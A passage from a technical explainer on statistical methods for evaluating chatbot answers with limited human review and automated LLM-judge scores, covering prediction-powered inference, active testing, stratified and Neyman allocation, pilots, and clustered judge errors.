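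The proof that the method is never worse applies to large samples and assumes the team can learn the best ρ. Li and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen allowance can push the rule too close to equal chances or too far from them. The chatbot team would struggle to learn much with 200 reviews, since a random first batch of 50 would contain only about five hard answers. A fixed half-and-half mixture is easier to defend, and Zrnic and Candès use it as their default when they select cases one at a time.

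### How much human review to buy

So far the number of reviews has been fixed. Angelopoulos and colleagues instead fix the total budget and choose how many outputs to collect as well as what share of them people should review. If every output has the same chance of review, the best share is:

p = √[(c_g / c_h) × MSE / (Var(H) − MSE)]

Here c_g and c_h are the costs of an automated and a human grade, MSE is the judge's mean squared gap, and Var(H) is the variance of the human grades. The formula applies only when the judge passes the accuracy test in the first section. Otherwise, people should grade every output the team can afford to collect. Suppose a human review costs $5 and a judge's score costs $0.01. People should then review 5.8% of the outputs with judge A, whose mean squared gap is 0.10, and 2.3% with the more accurate judge in the table, whose mean squared gap is 0.034.

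The active version makes the chance of review proportional to the expected size of the judge's error, up to a threshold above which people review every output. In simulations, the savings shrank as the judge's error grew relative to the variance of the human grades, and as the judge's cost rose relative to that of a human review. They grew as the judge's accuracy varied more from one output to another. If the judge is equally reliable on every output, each output has the same chance of review, as with the fixed share.

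Pass-or-fail grades limit the last of these conditions. A judge that is nearly always right makes few errors, so its accuracy varies little. The best possible case is a judge whose mistakes the team can predict perfectly.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the policies by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. The cheap grader was a small fine-tuned model. The expensive grader was another LLM, called ten times per comparison, so the estimates were not checked against human judgments. With settings learned from comparisons of other models, the active policy needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of five percentage points.

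The savings were smaller when there was no related data and the first 200 examples went to the expensive grader to learn the settings. For the chatbot team, that would use up the whole review budget. In a test using human labels for whether answers were correct and supported by a cited document, active selection did only slightly better than a fixed share. A version given the cheap grader's true errors often did far better, so the main obstacle was predicting where that grader would be wrong.

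### Active testing of language models

Machine-learning researchers developed a parallel method under the name active testing, which Kossen and others introduced in *Active Testing* (2021). It chooses cases one at a time and can use the grades so far to decide what to select next. Each choice is a random draw from the cases that remain, so the chances change at every step and the weights have to allow for this. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) derived suitable weights. For the case chosen at step m of M, from a pool of N, the weight is:

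v = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

Here q is the chance that the case had of being chosen at that step, and the estimate is the average of the weighted grades. At step m, N − m + 1 cases are left, so if all are equally likely to be chosen, (N − m + 1)q is 1 and the weight is also 1. In the first of 200 draws from 10,000 answers, an answer with five times the chance it would have under uniform sampling gets a weight of 0.22, and one with a fifth of that chance gets 4.92. If people review the entire pool, every weight is 1 and the estimate is exact. The estimate is unbiased at any sample size, even though earlier grades influence later choices.

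The method sets the chances with a surrogate, a model that predicts the correct label for each case. It favours cases where the surrogate predicts a large loss for the tested model, meaning a large penalty for a wrong or overconfident prediction. In the original method, developers retrained the surrogate as labels arrived. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found this unnecessary. Their surrogate was an LLM that they gave a few labelled examples in its prompt and never updated. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model ten times larger.

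On four text-classification tasks, this lowered the estimate's squared error by a median of 32% compared with random selection. Random selection would need about one and a half times as many labels to reach the same error.

The same experiments also tested a method that uses the surrogate to fill in all the missing labels and averages the results, so like kriging it depends on its model being right. With the fixed, low-compute surrogate, this method did well on one dataset for one of the tested models but was otherwise much worse than weighting real labels. A poor surrogate makes the weighted estimate noisier, but when it fills in the labels, its errors are included directly in the average.

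Active testing failed in one case, where a 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided the testing of a model of the same size on movie-review sentences. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels. They inspected the 45 examples with the largest losses and found that 75% were mislabelled, and the method worked again once they removed examples with large losses. Both models were probably confident and right about the mislabelled examples, so these had little chance of selection and a high weight when selected. The wrong labels gave them very large losses, which the weights then multiplied. A careless human review of an easy chatbot answer would distort the estimate in the same way. The team should get a second opinion on reviews that combine a high weight with a surprising grade, but it should also recheck some unsurprising ones, or it will correct mistakes in only one direction.

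A team runs its evaluation only once, so it also needs to estimate the error from that single run. Berrada and colleagues do this by resampling the weighted losses many times and measuring how much the average varies. Their approximate 95% intervals for the error contained the true value 88% of the time overall and about 94% in most runs with at least 100 labels. The resampling ignores the dependence between successive choices, so it has no theoretical guarantee.

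*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses automated grades to correct the estimate, which the method above doesn't do. It applies the weights to what remains of each loss after subtracting the automated prediction. Ordinary active testing favours reviewing a terrible answer even if the judge correctly predicts that it's terrible, because the loss is large, while the corrected version favours answers that the judge is likely to misjudge. The corrected version outperformed earlier methods on numerical prediction and image classification, but the study didn't test language models. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends active testing to free-form answers. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered methods to rankings from adaptively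 chosen pairs of models.

### The factor-of-two limit

With PPI++ and equal-chance sampling, n human reviews combined with a judge's scores give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) reviews without a judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for pass-or-fail scores no unbiased method can do better without modelling the individual prompts. They also show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge grades correctly at least half the time but no more often than the tested model succeeds. In that case, the judge can at most double the effective number of human reviews, however many outputs it scores.

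The chatbot example shows where the limit comes from. The chatbot succeeds on 80% of answers, so suppose the judge's verdicts are also right on 80%. The most useful judge with that accuracy makes all its mistakes by failing good answers. It correctly passes 60% of the pool and fails the other 40%, half of which are good. The passed answers are all good, so they add no variance, while the failed answers are equally likely to be good or bad and have a variance of 0.25. The remaining variance is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, compared with 0.16 without the judge, so 200 reviews give at most the precision of 320, a factor of 1.6. For a chatbot with a higher success rate, the same calculation gives a factor closer to 2.

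High agreement with human graders doesn't guarantee that an automated judge will save any reviews. Suppose 95% of answers are good and a judge marks a random 5% of all answers as bad. It agrees with people 90.5% of the time and its average score is right, but its grades have zero correlation with the human grades, so it saves no reviews.

In tests on the MMLU exam, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below 2 when GPT-4 judged conversations from MT-Bench, though it came close for some models. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts helped a little. The factor was still below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5, but slightly above 2 for a model a few points weaker than the judge. The models in these tests are from 2024 or earlier, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the model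 it is judging, not on their generation.

The result has several exceptions. The most important is a judge that grades more accurately than the chatbot answers, which is plausible when checking is easier than solving, for example because the judge has a list of correct doses. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the chatbot, the ceiling rises from 2 to 4. The judge in the table makes only about a third as many. Without that advantage, its scores could not make each review worth about 4.7 ordinary ones when every answer is equally likely to be selected for review. A team should not expect standard errors as small as the table's unless it has evidence that its judge is this accurate.

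A team can also exceed the limit by giving some outputs a higher chance of review than others, because the theorem assumes equal chances. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that model the individual prompts, such as kriging, or estimates that allow some bias, but these give up the guarantee that comes from the random draw alone. The limit still applies when the cheaper raters are human. If crowdworkers judge medical answers less accurately than the chatbot writes them, their ratings can at most halve the number of expert reviews needed.

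## Whether directed review beats a simple stratified sample

Active selection and prediction-powered inference usually look good against a plain random sample. But a team with automated scores can also use them in a simpler way. It sorts the 10,000 answers by judge A's score and cuts the list into groups. It then reviews the same share of every group, choosing the answers at random, and combines the results:

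estimate = Σₕ aₕ ȳₕ

Here aₕ is the share of the pool in group h, and ȳₕ is the average human grade of the reviewed answers in that group. This estimate is the stratified human mean. Judge A's scores determine the groups but don't appear in the formula, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the scores are.

### What the groups achieve

With nₕ reviews in group h, and ignoring a small correction for the finite pool, the variance is:

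variance = Σₕ aₕ² Sₕ² / nₕ

where Sₕ is the standard deviation of the human grades in the group. A plain random sample can include too many low-scoring answers by chance. Grouping removes this source of error, because every group always gets its share of the reviews. The table shows an example with three groups and 200 reviews.

| Judge A's score | Share of pool | Accepted by people | Standard deviation | Proportional reviews | Neyman reviews |
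|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 98% | 0.14 | 100 | 49 |
| Middle | 30% | 80% | 0.40 | 60 | 84 |
| Low | 20% | 35% | 0.48 | 40 | 67 |

A plain random sample of 200 has a standard error of 2.8 points. Dividing the 200 reviews among the groups in proportion to their size lowers this to 2.3 points, which a plain random sample would need about 310 reviews to reach.

The last column shows Neyman allocation, named after Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934. One more review in group h lowers the variance by aₕ²Sₕ² / [nₕ(nₕ + 1)]. If the team always gives the next review to the group where it lowers the variance most, each group's share of the reviews ends up roughly proportional to aₕSₕ. Large groups and groups with varied grades therefore get more reviews. In the example, the standard error falls to 2.0 points.

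If S̄ is the average of the standard deviations, weighted by group size, Neyman allocation lowers the variance of the proportional sample by:

Σₕ aₕ (Sₕ − S̄)² / n

The gain is large only if the standard deviations differ a lot between groups. For pass-or-fail grades, the standard deviation is 0.50 when people accept half of the answers and 0.46 when they accept 30% or 70%. It approaches zero only when nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail. Most of the gain therefore comes from moving reviews away from groups where nearly all answers seem to pass or nearly all seem to fail. Before any review, the team can identify these groups only from the judge's scores.

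### A test with hidden human grades

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more elaborate methods beat the proportional stratified sample. The researchers used pools in which people had already graded every output, hid the grades, and revealed each one only when a method selected that output. This let them compare every estimate with the true average.

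Three of the pools contain pairs of chatbot responses with human preferences: 648 pairs from AlpacaFarm, 2,870 from Chatbot Arena and 2,017 from HelpSteer3. Two LLM judges, a Mistral and a Qwen model, scored every pair in both orders. Arena also provided a second target, the difference between GPT-4's results against Claude and against GPT-3.5. Four targets and two judges gave eight preference tests. The fourth pool, AttributedQA, covers 19 question-answering systems that cite a source for each answer. People judged whether the source supported the answer for 1,000 answers per system, and an automated grader called AutoAIS scored the same answers.

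In the main tests, each method could reveal a quarter of the grades. The baseline used ten score groups, or ten within each category where a pool had natural categories such as coding tasks. To measure the effects of sampling and estimation separately, Liu and colleagues compared corrections on the same reviewed outputs, and compared ways of dividing up the reviews with the estimator held fixed.

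The table gives each method's mean squared error divided by that of the proportional stratified mean, so figures below 1 are improvements. The two "best possible" rows use all the human grades, which no real team would have.

| Method | Eight preference tests | 19 AttributedQA systems |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible linear correction | 0.965 to 0.990 | 0.947 to 0.985 |
| Correction fitted to the reviews | 1.001 to 1.005 | 0.975 to 1.004 |
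| Best possible division of reviews | 0.889 to 0.990 | 0.307 to 0.922 |
| Division based on the grader's confidence | 0.929 to 1.039 | 0.505 to 1.717 |
| Active inference | 0.991 to 1.254 | 0.731 to 1.651 |
| Robust active inference | 1.059 to 1.320 | 0.829 to 1.353 |

A simple stratified sample is hard to beat because grouping by score already reduces error a lot. In the preference tests, the error without score groups was 1.07 to 1.62 times as large as with them. On AttributedQA, with only 50 reviews per system, grouping removed 32% to 66% of the error. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores, so it came from the information in the scores.

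### Correction after grouping

Grouping and linear correction largely use the same information, so a team that has done one gains little from the other. Without groups, a fitted linear correction lowered the error in the preference tests by 5.5% to 38.4%. After grouping, even the best linear correction removed only 1.00% to 5.27% of the remaining error. Answers in the same group have similar scores, so the scores can't explain much of the difference between their human grades.

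Correction can also do harm when the team has to estimate too much from a few reviews. Fitting a separate coefficient for each of the ten groups raised the error in the preference tests by about 3% to 9%.

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) found the same overlap when estimating the accuracy of image classifiers in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. They recommend sampling from each score group in proportion to its size if the team hasn't yet chosen its sample, and correcting the estimate if it already has a simple random sample.

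*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) studies another correction, which estimates how often a judge accepts correct and incorrect answers, then uses those rates to infer the true accuracy from the judge's overall acceptance rate. Unlike PPI++, this method can do much worse than ignoring the judge. On the MMLU-Pro exam, it would have needed fewer human labels than a plain random sample for only 6 of 56 pairings of a judge with a tested model, even under idealised assumptions. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but the method would still have needed four times as many labels as random sampling.

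### When the grader is wrongly certain

Dividing the reviews unequally can help more than correction, but it is riskier. Liu and colleagues estimated each group's standard deviation from the grader's own probabilities. For AttributedQA, the estimate is √(s̄(1 − s̄)), where s̄ is the group's average score. Neyman allocation based on these estimates lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems. The change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

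The largest reduction was for a system called RTR-2. In each of its five lowest-scoring groups, every answer had the same human grade, so reviewing many of them would have been a waste. The grader's scores correctly moved reviews to groups with more varied grades.

The largest increase was for a system called Post + rerank. AutoAIS gave the answers in the system's top group scores of almost 1, which implied that reviewing them would reveal almost nothing, so the allocation rule cut the group's quota from 25 reviews to 5. But only 77% of these answers had passed human review. The group has 100 answers, so its contribution to the variance is proportional to 1/n − 1/100, where n is the number reviewed. The cut raised this factor from 0.03 to 0.19, more than sixfold.

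"Rerank" in the system's name means it used AutoAIS to rank candidate sources. The only other system that did so had the second-largest increase in error, at 51.3%. The ranking probably contributed to the error in both systems, because a system that picks the sources a grader scores highest will also pick sources the grader overrates, which makes high scores less trustworthy. If developers had trained the chatbot to score well with judge A, the team should expect the same problem.

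Liu and colleagues then changed the grader's confidence artificially. For a pass-or-fail grade, a temperature T turns the probability p into:

p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

A temperature of 0.5 sharpens a probability of 0.8 to 0.94, and a temperature of 2 softens it to 0.67. Sharpening raised the error in 26 of the 27 tests, while softening lowered it in 20. Softening also brought the quotas closer to proportional in 25 tests. In one test, softening reduced the error even though the softened scores matched the human grades less well. Some of the benefit may therefore come from less extreme quotas.

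Fogliato and colleagues saw the same failure on the Pascal VOC 2007 photographs, where Neyman allocation gave too few labels to the images with the highest predicted accuracy. In some of their tests, it did worse than plain random sampling. Neyman allocation became reliable after they calibrated a stronger model's scores against human labels, but the calibration used half of each dataset.

Sampling some groups at higher rates than others sometimes improves the estimate very little. Choi and colleagues grouped 8,000 GPT-5.5 exam answers by the model's stated confidence and estimated its accuracy from 200 labels. The typical error was about 2.8 percentage points with a plain random sample, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with ideal Neyman allocation. Reviewing equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.56 points, because most answers were in the high-confidence group, which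 got far too few reviews.

The best evidence in favour of unequal allocation comes from *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. In this method, a small model answers each question ten times, and the team groups questions by how much the meanings of those answers vary. If p is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one, the number of labels for a group of size N is proportional to:

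N × [√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75]

The square root is never more than 0.5, so a question in one group is at most 1.67 times (1.25/0.75) as likely to be reviewed as a question in another. This prevents the kind of cut that hurt Post + rerank. On one set of exam questions, the method's average error was 83.7% of random sampling's, compared with 91.4% for proportional allocation and 82.8% for ideal Neyman allocation. Individual results are noisy (with 100 labels, the method appeared to beat the ideal allocation by five points), but the average over five budgets suggests a real gain. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and only questions with a definite answer.

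These results are compatible because the value of unequal allocation depends on the pool. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) derives a version of Neyman allocation for corrected estimates. It assigns more human review to groups where the gaps between human grades and automated scores vary most. The paper finds that stratification helps when a grader's errors are larger or more biased in some groups than in others. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* likewise reports the greatest savings when an LLM predicts human ratings well in some groups and poorly in others.

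### Active selection against two baselines

Whether active methods perform better also depends on the baseline. Liu and colleagues compared robust active inference with a version that used the same pilot and correction but gave every remaining answer an equal chance of review. The robust method had a lower error for 18 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. It had a lower error than the stratified human mean for only four systems, while ordinary active inference did so for seven.

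The robust method had this result even though it went over its nominal budget of 250 reviews in about 48% of runs, which can happen because it controls only the expected number. Adjusting for the number of reviews each method used didn't change either count. Active testing within the score groups also made little difference, with errors from 5% lower to 2% higher than choosing at random within each group.

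ProEval's tests compared it with random sampling, so its advantage over a stratified sample could be smaller. That advantage probably wouldn't disappear where score histories work well, because they cut ProEval's average error by more than three quarters, while score groups reduced the typical error on AttributedQA by at most about 42%. But the two studies used different data and budgets.

### Paying for a pilot

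If the team doesn't trust judge A's confidence, it can use some of the 200 reviews for a pilot, a small first round that shows where human grades vary. The team has to use those reviews before it knows where they are most useful, and the reviewers have to work in two rounds.

Estimates from a small pilot can easily be misleading. If 40 reviews are spread evenly over ten groups, each group gets four. In a group where people accept 90% of the answers, all four will be accepted 66% of the time. When that happens, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and Neyman allocation would assign no more reviews to that group.

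Economists have studied this problem in experiments with a treatment group and a control group. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that with normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, Neyman allocation does worse than an even split unless one group's standard deviation is at least 1.43 times the other's. With a pilot of 50, the threshold falls to 1.23. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, simulated designs based on four field experiments. With a pilot of 30, the average loss from Neyman allocation was infinite in six of nine cases, because the pilot sometimes left one group with no further observations.

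Yamin proposes replacing each estimated standard deviation with the midpoint of its confidence interval. After a small pilot, all the intervals are wide and have similar midpoints, so the allocation stays close to even. It moves towards Neyman allocation as the pilot grows. Yamin also suggests a pilot of about n^(2/3) observations for a total budget of n. For the team's 200 reviews, that would be 34, or only three or four per group with ten groups.

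The team must also decide how to combine the pilot with the later reviews. Averaging all the grades in each group can bias the estimate. Suppose people accept 90% of the answers in a group and the team reviews four of them in the pilot. If all four pass, it reviews two more, and otherwise it reviews 20 more. The pilot then supplies four of the six grades when it overstates the acceptance rate, but only four of the 24 when it understates it. On average, the estimate is 93.3% instead of 90%.

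One unbiased alternative is to use the pilot grades only for the pilot answers and estimate the rest of the pool from the later reviews. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this raised the error by about 19% when the pilot used a fifth of the reviews, even when the final quotas stayed proportional. For the chatbot team, the increase would be about 25%, because its 200 reviews cover a smaller share of the pool.

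With simple averaging, the quotas learned from the pilot beat the proportional sample for 14 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. But a rule that ignored the pilot grades beat the learned quotas for all 19. It divided the first fifth of the reviews in proportion to group size and the rest according to the grader's confidence. This rule beat the proportional sample for 17 systems, and its worst result was a 25% increase in error, compared with 71.7% when the grader's confidence determined all the quotas. In the eight preference tests, its error ranged from 8% lower than the proportional sample's to about 1% higher. The first fifth ensures that no group gets too few reviews, even where the grader's confidence is high. The chatbot team could use this rule in a single round of review, because none of the quotas depend on human grades.

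Liu and colleagues did find that the pilot could be useful if they averaged the learned quotas with those based on the grader's confidence. This is a form of shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate towards a more stable one. For 17 of 19 systems on AttributedQA, the averaged quotas gave a lower error than the rule that ignored the pilot grades. The median reduction was 7.4%. Averaging helped in only one of the eight preference tests.

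### Confidence intervals

A lower error doesn't guarantee a trustworthy confidence interval. With the shrunken quotas, 95% confidence intervals contained the true average only 88.09% to 93.54% of the time, depending on the system. With the rule that ignored the pilot grades, they did so 93.75% to 95.08% of the time.

The bias from averaging pilot and later grades is part of the problem, but the estimated interval width can also be wrong. Suppose people accept 98% of the answers in a group and the team reviews 20. About 67% of the time, all 20 pass and the estimated variance for that group is zero. The rest of the time the estimate is too high, so it is right on average but usually too low. Liu and colleagues found this pattern with an unbiased estimator and learned quotas. The variance estimate was accurate on average, but its median was only 55% to 75% of the true value, and the intervals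 contained the true average 85% to 93% of the time. Using the true variance instead raised coverage to between 94% and 95%.

Small groups can cause the same problem even without a pilot. When 100 reviews of Post + rerank were divided into groups by the grader's confidence, the intervals contained the true average only 85.5% of the time. The team can reduce this risk by using fewer, larger groups.

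### Rankings

More accurate estimates for most systems can still produce a worse ranking. With 250 reviews per AttributedQA system, allocating reviews according to the grader's confidence lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems. But this allocation identified the best system in 97.21% of simulations, compared with 99.07% for the proportional sample. With 100 reviews per system, it chose the wrong system as best in 14.21% of simulations, compared with 10.10% for the proportional sample.

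A ranking depends on the differences between estimates:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If reviewers grade two systems on the same questions, an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, and much of the error cancels in the difference between them. Suppose each estimate has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, so their difference also has a variance of 1. If new quotas lower each variance to 0.9 but leave fewer questions in common, the correlation might fall to 0.3, and the variance of the difference would rise to 1.26. In the AttributedQA tests, the loss of covariance accounted for about 80% of the increase in the average variance of the differences.

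The new quotas also made the choice of winner less reliable, because they raised the error for the best system by 51.3%. That system was the other one that used AutoAIS to rank its sources. When it was compared with its two closest rivals, most of the increase in error came from the larger variances of the individual estimates.

If the goal is to pick a winner, the team can favour requests on which the candidates' answers differ, using a rule like the one in the first section. In *Which LLM to pick?*, Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026) use a similar approach for requests that arrive one at a time. Their method needed up to 71.67% fewer annotations than competing methods, though they scored responses by similarity to reference answers, not by human grades.

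### Untested cases

Liu and colleagues didn't test spatial models such as kriging. They grouped answers by score and a few broad categories, so an answer about drug doses and a poem with the same score can be in the same group. If human reviewers accept these two kinds of answer at different rates, kriging might detect a pattern that the score groups miss.

Each test also used only one grader's scores. With judges A and B, the team could first separate the answers the judges disagree on, then group the rest by score. The study provides no evidence on whether this is better than grouping by the average of the two scores.

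The conditions were also easier than the chatbot team's. The main tests had a review budget of a quarter of each pool, and many of the human grades combined several people's judgments. On HelpSteer3 with the Qwen judge, the gain from unequal allocation fell from 7.13% to 2.57% when the budget was 5% of the pool. With 100 reviews, five score groups per category worked slightly better than ten, because with ten, most groups got only two reviews each.

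Finally, the study measured averages and rankings, not the ability to find rare failures. A proportional sample would still contain too few drug-dose questions to show a pattern. It does include answers that judge A scores highly, which a rule based on the judge's uncertainty might skip. But if 5% of the answers in the top tenth of scores are unacceptable, the 20 reviews there would have about a 36% chance of finding none of them.

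## When a grader's errors cluster across similar outputs

Judge A may give high scores to many unacceptable answers for the same reason. If A doesn't detect wrong digits, for example, it will overrate many answers about drug doses and few others. Statisticians call such errors dependent across cases, because if A overrated one dose answer, it has probably overrated others. The affected answers may share a topic, language or style, or come from the same model.

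A constant bias is the same for every answer, such as six points too high, but clustered errors have a different average in each group. If a grader is too lenient on answers about doses and too strict on poems, its errors may cancel out over the whole pool but still give a wrong picture of where the model fails.

When one judge's errors cluster, the number of answers overstates the evidence. This is also different from judges sharing errors, where the number of judges overstates the evidence, as it did when Kohli's nine judges were worth about two.

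Errors can be both shared across judges and clustered. When all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong, 51% of the confusions came from wrongly answering "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of items.

### Evidence of clustering

Research on search engines allows a direct test of whether a grader's errors cluster across similar outputs, because people have already judged thousands of passages for a small number of queries. In *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) compared human labels with those of four LLM judges on two public collections, with a total of 97 queries and about 20,600 judgments. They embedded each query-passage pair, grouped similar pairs, and measured how well the LLM judges' labels matched the human labels in each group.

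Agreement on the same query could be high in one group and low in another. On the ten most unstable queries in each collection, the gap was at least 0.5 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Many of these queries asked for definitions. For a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, people accepted passages about coverage of two kinds of breathing machine, but the judges rejected them. For "nonconformity in earth science", the judges interpreted "nonconformity" in its social sense, so they rejected geology passages.

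Pairs unlike any others caused less trouble than pairs in dense groups. A rule that sends the most isolated outputs to people could therefore miss the worst clusters. Some of the variation between groups may be chance, because agreement is noisy in small groups and the study reports the gap between the best and worst groups. Mohtadi and Demartini suggest having people assess only the unstable cases and relying on LLM judges for the rest. This would require fewer human reviews, but nobody would notice if a judge started to fail in a group that had looked stable.

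A judge's errors can also depend on language. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had six LLM judges score the work of coding agents on 55 tasks, with prompts in eight languages. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o gave scores that averaged 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English but 11.3 points lower in Spanish. In 7 of the 15 pairs of judges, which judge was more generous depended on the language.

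A grader's errors can also cluster on a particular model's answers. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, studied 18 models, three of which also served as judges. They measured how often pairs of models failed together on 1,000 biology and psychology questions, beyond what the questions' difficulty would predict. The judges then graded answers to 1,000 different questions about law and business. If a judge and a model tended to fail together, the judge's passes for that model were wrong more often than its passes for other models. The rank correlation was 0.51 on these questions and 0.44 on a set of mathematics problems.

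This measure has a weakness, because a judge's passes are less reliable for a weak model even if the judge treats every model alike. Suppose a judge passes 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model is right 90% of the time, about 97% of the judge's passes are correct. If the model is right only 60% of the time, the figure falls to 83%. Part of the drop in reliability may therefore come from the models' accuracy. Kuai and colleagues also say their data can't establish what causes the dependence.

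Such favouritism would be a serious problem for the team comparing an old and a new version of its chatbot. If judge A overrates the new version's style, the same error recurs across all 5,000 of that version's answers, and grading more answers would not average it out.

### How many independent errors the scores contain

Suppose judge A's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the 10,000 answers fall into 20 topics of 500. Errors on answers in the same topic have a correlation of 0.3, and errors in different topics are independent. The formula for correlated averages from the first section gives the effective number:

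10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.3) = 66

The average of A's scores therefore has a standard error of 0.2/√66, or about 0.025. If the team treated the errors as independent, it would calculate 0.2/√10,000 = 0.002, which is twelve times too small.

This is because the error variance of 0.04 has two parts. Biases that apply to a whole topic contribute 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012, and errors on individual answers contribute the other 0.028. Averaging 10,000 scores almost eliminates the individual errors, but there are only 20 topic biases to average. Even a million answers from the same topics would be equivalent to fewer than 67 with independent errors. If the correlation were 0.05, the 10,000 scores would still be equivalent to only about 385.

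Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard correction for this problem, clustered standard errors, to the evaluation of language models. If sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average of all n scores, the formula is:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If scores within a cluster tend to be high or low together, most of the products are positive and the variance rises. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

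Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. These figures describe correlation in the models' scores, but the same formula applies to correlation in a judge's errors.

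Standard errors can depend on how the data are clustered. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) clustered people's votes in Chatbot Arena by prompt and found almost no change in the standard errors, because users rarely submit the same prompt. Clustering by topic could still change them, since it would group many different prompts together.

Clustered standard errors are also less reliable when there are few clusters. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much judges' verdicts depend on prompt wording, tested 25 models from eight vendors and treated each vendor as a cluster. For its 95% intervals, it replaced the usual multiplier of 1.96 with the value for eight clusters, about 2.36. With 20 topics as clusters, the multiplier would be 2.09.

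### A model in which the bias varies

Clustered standard errors correct the stated uncertainty of an average, but they don't show where the judge is wrong. To map its bias, the team can use this model:

score = human grade + bias + noise

sᵢ = qᵢ + b(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here qᵢ is the quality of answer i, meaning the average grade people would give it. The bias b depends on the answer's position x in the pool and changes smoothly across similar answers. The noise ε is independent for each answer.

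The model's source is an engineering problem. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, wanted to combine a few runs of a slow, detailed simulation with many runs of a fast approximation. Their example used two versions of an oil reservoir simulator. *Conglomerate Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Process Modeling, with Application to Heavy-Ion Collisions* (2022) gives their model in this form:

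expensive output = ρ × cheap output + δ(x)

The number ρ allows for a difference in scale. The discrepancy δ is a Gaussian process, so it can be large for some inputs and small for others. *Constrained Bayesian Optimisation with Multiple Information Sources* (2026) explains that δ corrects the cheap source's systematic errors and that the method learns ρ together with the model's other parameters. If ρ is 1, δ is the judge's bias with the opposite sign.

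The method is closely related to co-kriging, an extension of kriging that predicts one quantity from measurements of several related ones. *Recursive Nearest Neighbor Co-Kriging Models for Big Multiple Fidelity Spatial Data Sets* (2023) adapts it to maps by allowing for measurement noise and letting the scale factor vary with location.

To use co-kriging, the team needs a covariance for every pair of measurements. If quality and bias are independent, these are:

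| Pair of measurements on different answers | Covariance |
|---|---|
| Two human grades | covariance of the qualities |
| A human grade and a judge's score | covariance of the qualities |
| Two scores from the same judge | covariance of the qualities + covariance of the biases |

The team can put these covariances into the kriging equations from the second section. Because of the last row, the model accounts for the possibility that one bias could have raised all 500 high scores in a topic, whereas a model without varying bias would treat them as 500 separate pieces of evidence that the answers are good.

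### Why scores can't separate quality from bias

Suppose judge A's average score for medical answers is 0.2 below its average for the pool. The medical answers may be worse, A may be too strict about medicine, or both. Each score depends only on the sum of quality and bias, so if we raise the assumed quality of every medical answer by 0.1 and lower the assumed bias by 0.1, every predicted score stays the same. These explanations therefore fit the scores equally well, even with a million medical answers.

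A statistical model will still produce an estimate, using its priors to divide the shortfall between the two explanations. Suppose its priors set the variance of quality across topics and the variance of A's topic biases both to 0.012. The model then attributes half of the shortfall to quality and half to bias. Its estimate of the medical answers' quality has a standard deviation of about 0.077, and more scores from A can't reduce that much.

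If the team treats the same bias as independent noise, with an error variance of 0.04 in each of the 500 scores, it calculates a standard deviation of √(0.04/500), or about 0.009, for their average. A 95% interval based on this figure would contain the medical answers' true average quality only about 13% of the time.

The same problem is well known in the calibration of computer simulations. *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015) discusses a simple case in which someone fits a straight line to data from a process that isn't quite linear:

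z = βx + δ(x) + ε

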